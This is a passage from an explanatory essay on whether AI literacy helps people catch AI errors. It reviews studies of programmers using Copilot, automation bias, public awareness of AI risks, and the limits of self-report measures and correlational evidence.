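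The available numbers come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the published article. In a sample of 542 programmers, advice-taking was 3.5 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of AI literacy. Bad advice lowered advice-taking by only 5.6 percent. On the next task, people who had received it took 9.4 percent less advice, even though the advice was good again. If these figures are right, most programmers barely distinguished the bad suggestion from a good one when they first saw it, and then became too suspicious. The literacy effect is also weak evidence of discernment unless it is split into effects on bad and good advice.

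OwnYourAI also reports that people with higher literacy more often attributed the error to information Copilot lacked, while others blamed the model in general. The first explanation is more useful because a programmer who understands it can expect the same error whenever Copilot has to guess what is in a file. Someone who decides that Copilot is bad at programming has no reason to check one suggestion more carefully than another.

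The measure of advice-taking is imperfect. It divides the difference between a person's first and final code by the difference between the first code and the suggestion:

weight of advice = change from first to final code ÷ difference between first code and suggestion

Zero means the person changed nothing, and one means roughly that they adopted the whole suggestion. Someone who copied the suggestion but deleted the three invented columns would have caught the error, yet would still count as taking most of the advice. The protocol therefore also included an analysis of how well the final code worked.

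### Earlier evidence

Older studies had linked familiarity with AI to less reliance on it. The protocol cites an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) on choosing antidepressants, in which clinicians who described themselves as unfamiliar with AI were seven times more likely to choose the treatment it recommended.

This figure is probably a ratio of odds. If it were a ratio of percentages, the familiar clinicians could have followed the AI at most 14 percent of the time, even if the others always followed it. With a ratio of odds, if the familiar clinicians matched the AI's choices half the time, the unfamiliar ones matched them about 88 percent of the time. That is still a large gap, but the familiar clinicians may have rejected good recommendations as well as bad ones.

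The relationship between AI literacy and judgment may not be a straight line. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in international security. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. A single correlation across everyone would hide this pattern. If it holds elsewhere, a short course could move a complete beginner towards over-reliance, even though experts rely on AI sensibly.

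### What people already know about AI failures

Most people have already heard the main message of a general warning. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about an invented chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios, based on publicly reported incidents, to illustrate 12 kinds of failure. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for nut-free recipes.

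Participants were widely aware of failures in the output, such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). They were often unaware of failures in how companies build and release these systems, such as problematic data collection. Li and colleagues argue that people can therefore be competent users without knowing about harms in a system's development. That is a good reason to teach people about those harms, but knowing how a company collected its data will rarely help a user notice an error in a particular answer.

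For people who already know that chatbots make things up, a one-line warning is only a reminder. Such reminders helped in some of the experiments on warnings.

But people who know that AI errs may still be wrong about how often. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants estimated before starting that ChatGPT alone would solve an average of 16.5 of the 20 logic problems. Afterwards, their average estimate was 17.7. (A few impossible answers above 20 seem to have raised both averages slightly.) ChatGPT actually solved fewer than 14. Working with it made their estimates worse because they never learned which answers were right.

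A briefing that gave the true error rate would have told these people something new, though not which six answers to doubt.

### Self-ratings, tests and behavior

Studies of AI literacy measure at least three things. On a questionnaire, people might say whether they can judge the quality of AI output. On a knowledge test, they might explain why language models invent references. Researchers can also observe whether people look up a reference and what they do when they can't find it. A person can do well on the first two measures without ever looking up a reference.

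Self-ratings of AI literacy are the easiest measure to collect but the least informative. People who know little about a subject may be unable to see what they are missing, a problem that Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge in their own questionnaire. The Estonian pupils who read a lesson on ChatGPT felt better informed about how it works but did not become clearly better at rejecting its wrong solutions.

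A test can at least show that someone doesn't know how a language model works, but that knowledge may have little to do with catching errors. The programmers needed to compare column names with a file, which they could do without being able to explain next-word prediction.

Self-reports of behavior have the same weakness as self-reports of knowledge. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) reports a survey of 382 students at an American university. The students' AI-literacy scores were related to how they said they used AI, and their beliefs about its value were related to how much they used it. The first result could mean that AI-literate students check more, or that students who like to see themselves as careful give careful-sounding answers to both sets of questions.

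Hossain also found that the most deliberate and critical users scored lowest on the usual measures of success, apparently because those measures are based on students' reports of what AI has helped them achieve. Students who deliberately limit their use of AI therefore score badly however well they write.

Records of what people did are better evidence than their own reports. For this reason, *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) collects complete transcripts of students' conversations with an AI teaching partner alongside an AI-literacy questionnaire. In the first study of logic problems, participants sent 11,944 messages. After Fernandes and colleagues removed the ones that mostly repeated the question, 3,074 were left, or about 0.6 per problem, and some of those were greetings. So people often took an answer without asking anything further, though some may have checked it outside the chat,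 for example on paper.

### Education, skill and time spent using AI

Even with perfect measures, a correlation could mislead, because people who know more about AI often know more about other things too. Suppose 100 strong programmers each catch 70 percent of an AI's errors and 100 weak programmers each catch 30 percent, whether or not they know anything about AI. If 80 of the strong programmers and 20 of the weak ones are AI-literate, the AI-literate group catches 62 percent of the errors and the other group catches 38 percent, a 24-point gap due entirely to programming skill.

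Education can have the same effect. Graduates may be more likely to have read about language models and also better at logic problems, so unless a study controls for education, a skill they learned elsewhere could look like an effect of AI literacy.

Time spent using AI could have the opposite effect. Heavy users probably rate their AI skills highly, and using AI may make people more confident. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who received AI advice at random became more confident in both themselves and the AI. Frequent use could therefore produce both high self-rated literacy and inflated estimates of one's score, even if lessons on AI made no one overconfident. Li and colleagues also cite a survey by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended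 to recognize its benefits. A questionnaire that mixes knowledge with experience would combine these two groups.

Researchers can adjust for such differences statistically. The programming protocol planned to adjust for coding performance, self-reported programming experience, age, gender and other factors. But three short tasks measure programming skill only roughly, so some of the influence of skill may remain in the result for AI literacy. The protocol also planned to adjust for trust and distrust. If literacy works partly by making people trust the AI less, this adjustment would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

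Even a perfectly adjusted correlation would be weak evidence about the effect of a two-hour course. A programmer may have learned when to doubt Copilot from years of fixing its mistakes, and slides can't replace that experience. A randomized trial of a course could measure both what participants know about AI and which of its answers they accept. If the course raised test scores but participants got no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, a lack of knowledge about AI was probably not what kept them from catching its errors.
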